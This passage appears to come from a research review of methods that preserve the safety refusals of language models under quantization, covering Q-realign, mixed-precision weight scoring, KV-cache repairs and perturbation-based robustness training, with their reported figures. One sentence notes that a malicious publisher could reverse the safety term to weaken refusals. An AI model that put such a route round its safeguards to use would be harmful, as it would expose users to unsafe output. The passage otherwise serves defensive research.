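| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |

These figures are averages over three runs. The safety gains are far larger than the accuracy losses. The repair took 1.4 GPU-hours and 7 GB of memory for a 7-billion-weight model, or about 40 minutes on a consumer RTX 4090. The main results do not include refusals of harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from the model becoming too cautious.

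Tan and colleagues provide direct evidence that an 8-bit model can keep strong refusals. However, the loss they repaired came from earlier fine-tuning, not from 8-bit rounding. Their results also show that the choice of quantization settings can greatly change behaviour even at 8 bits. A malicious publisher could in principle reverse the safety term and choose settings that weaken refusals.

### Protecting the parts that matter most

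Other repairs leave the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by how strongly it affects safety and fairness compared with general ability:

score = (I_safe − β · I_gen) + (I_fair − β · I_gen)

Each I is the average squared gradient, which measures how sharply the model's error on a set of examples changes with that weight. β sets how much general ability counts. The method keeps the highest-scoring weights in FP16 and rounds the rest to INT4. Al Hakim and colleagues report that this reduces the loss of safety and fairness without retraining. However, mixed formats are harder for a chip to process efficiently.

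For the KV cache, Xu and colleagues test which layers lose the most refusals, then choose between two repairs. One keeps the sensitive layers at 16 bits, and the other gives each group of 64 channels its own scale. With a 4-bit cache, keeping two layers at 16 bits reduced Qwen2.5-7B's lost refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%. With a 2-bit cache, using separate scales for each group reduced Gemma 2 9B's from 91.8% to 2.7%. The tests take about 35 GPU-minutes per model, and the repairs usually enlarge the quantized cache by no more than 7%, though one model needed 47%.

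*Aligned but Fragile* describes a way to make a model more robust before anyone quantizes it. After ordinary safety training, the method nudges the weights of the most sensitive layers in random directions and measures the error on safety examples. It estimates the direction of improvement as

g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v

where f is the error, θ the weights, v a random direction and β the size of the nudge. Because each estimate uses disturbed weights, training favours settings that still work after a small disturbance.

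With 4-bit weights and activations, the share of Llama-3-8B's replies classified as harmful by HarmBench's classifier fell from 25.7% to 14.7% after 100 steps of ordinary safety training, and to 12.3% after the extra stage. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary training. The extra stage took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the ordinary training, and used about a third as much memory.

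Of these repairs, only Q-realign has direct results at 8 bits. The contrastive loss, the cache repairs and the robustness training have results only at 4 bits or below, where there was more damage to repair. Researchers tested all four on chat models that answer without long reasoning, so it is unknown whether the repairs would keep working throughout a long reasoning trace.
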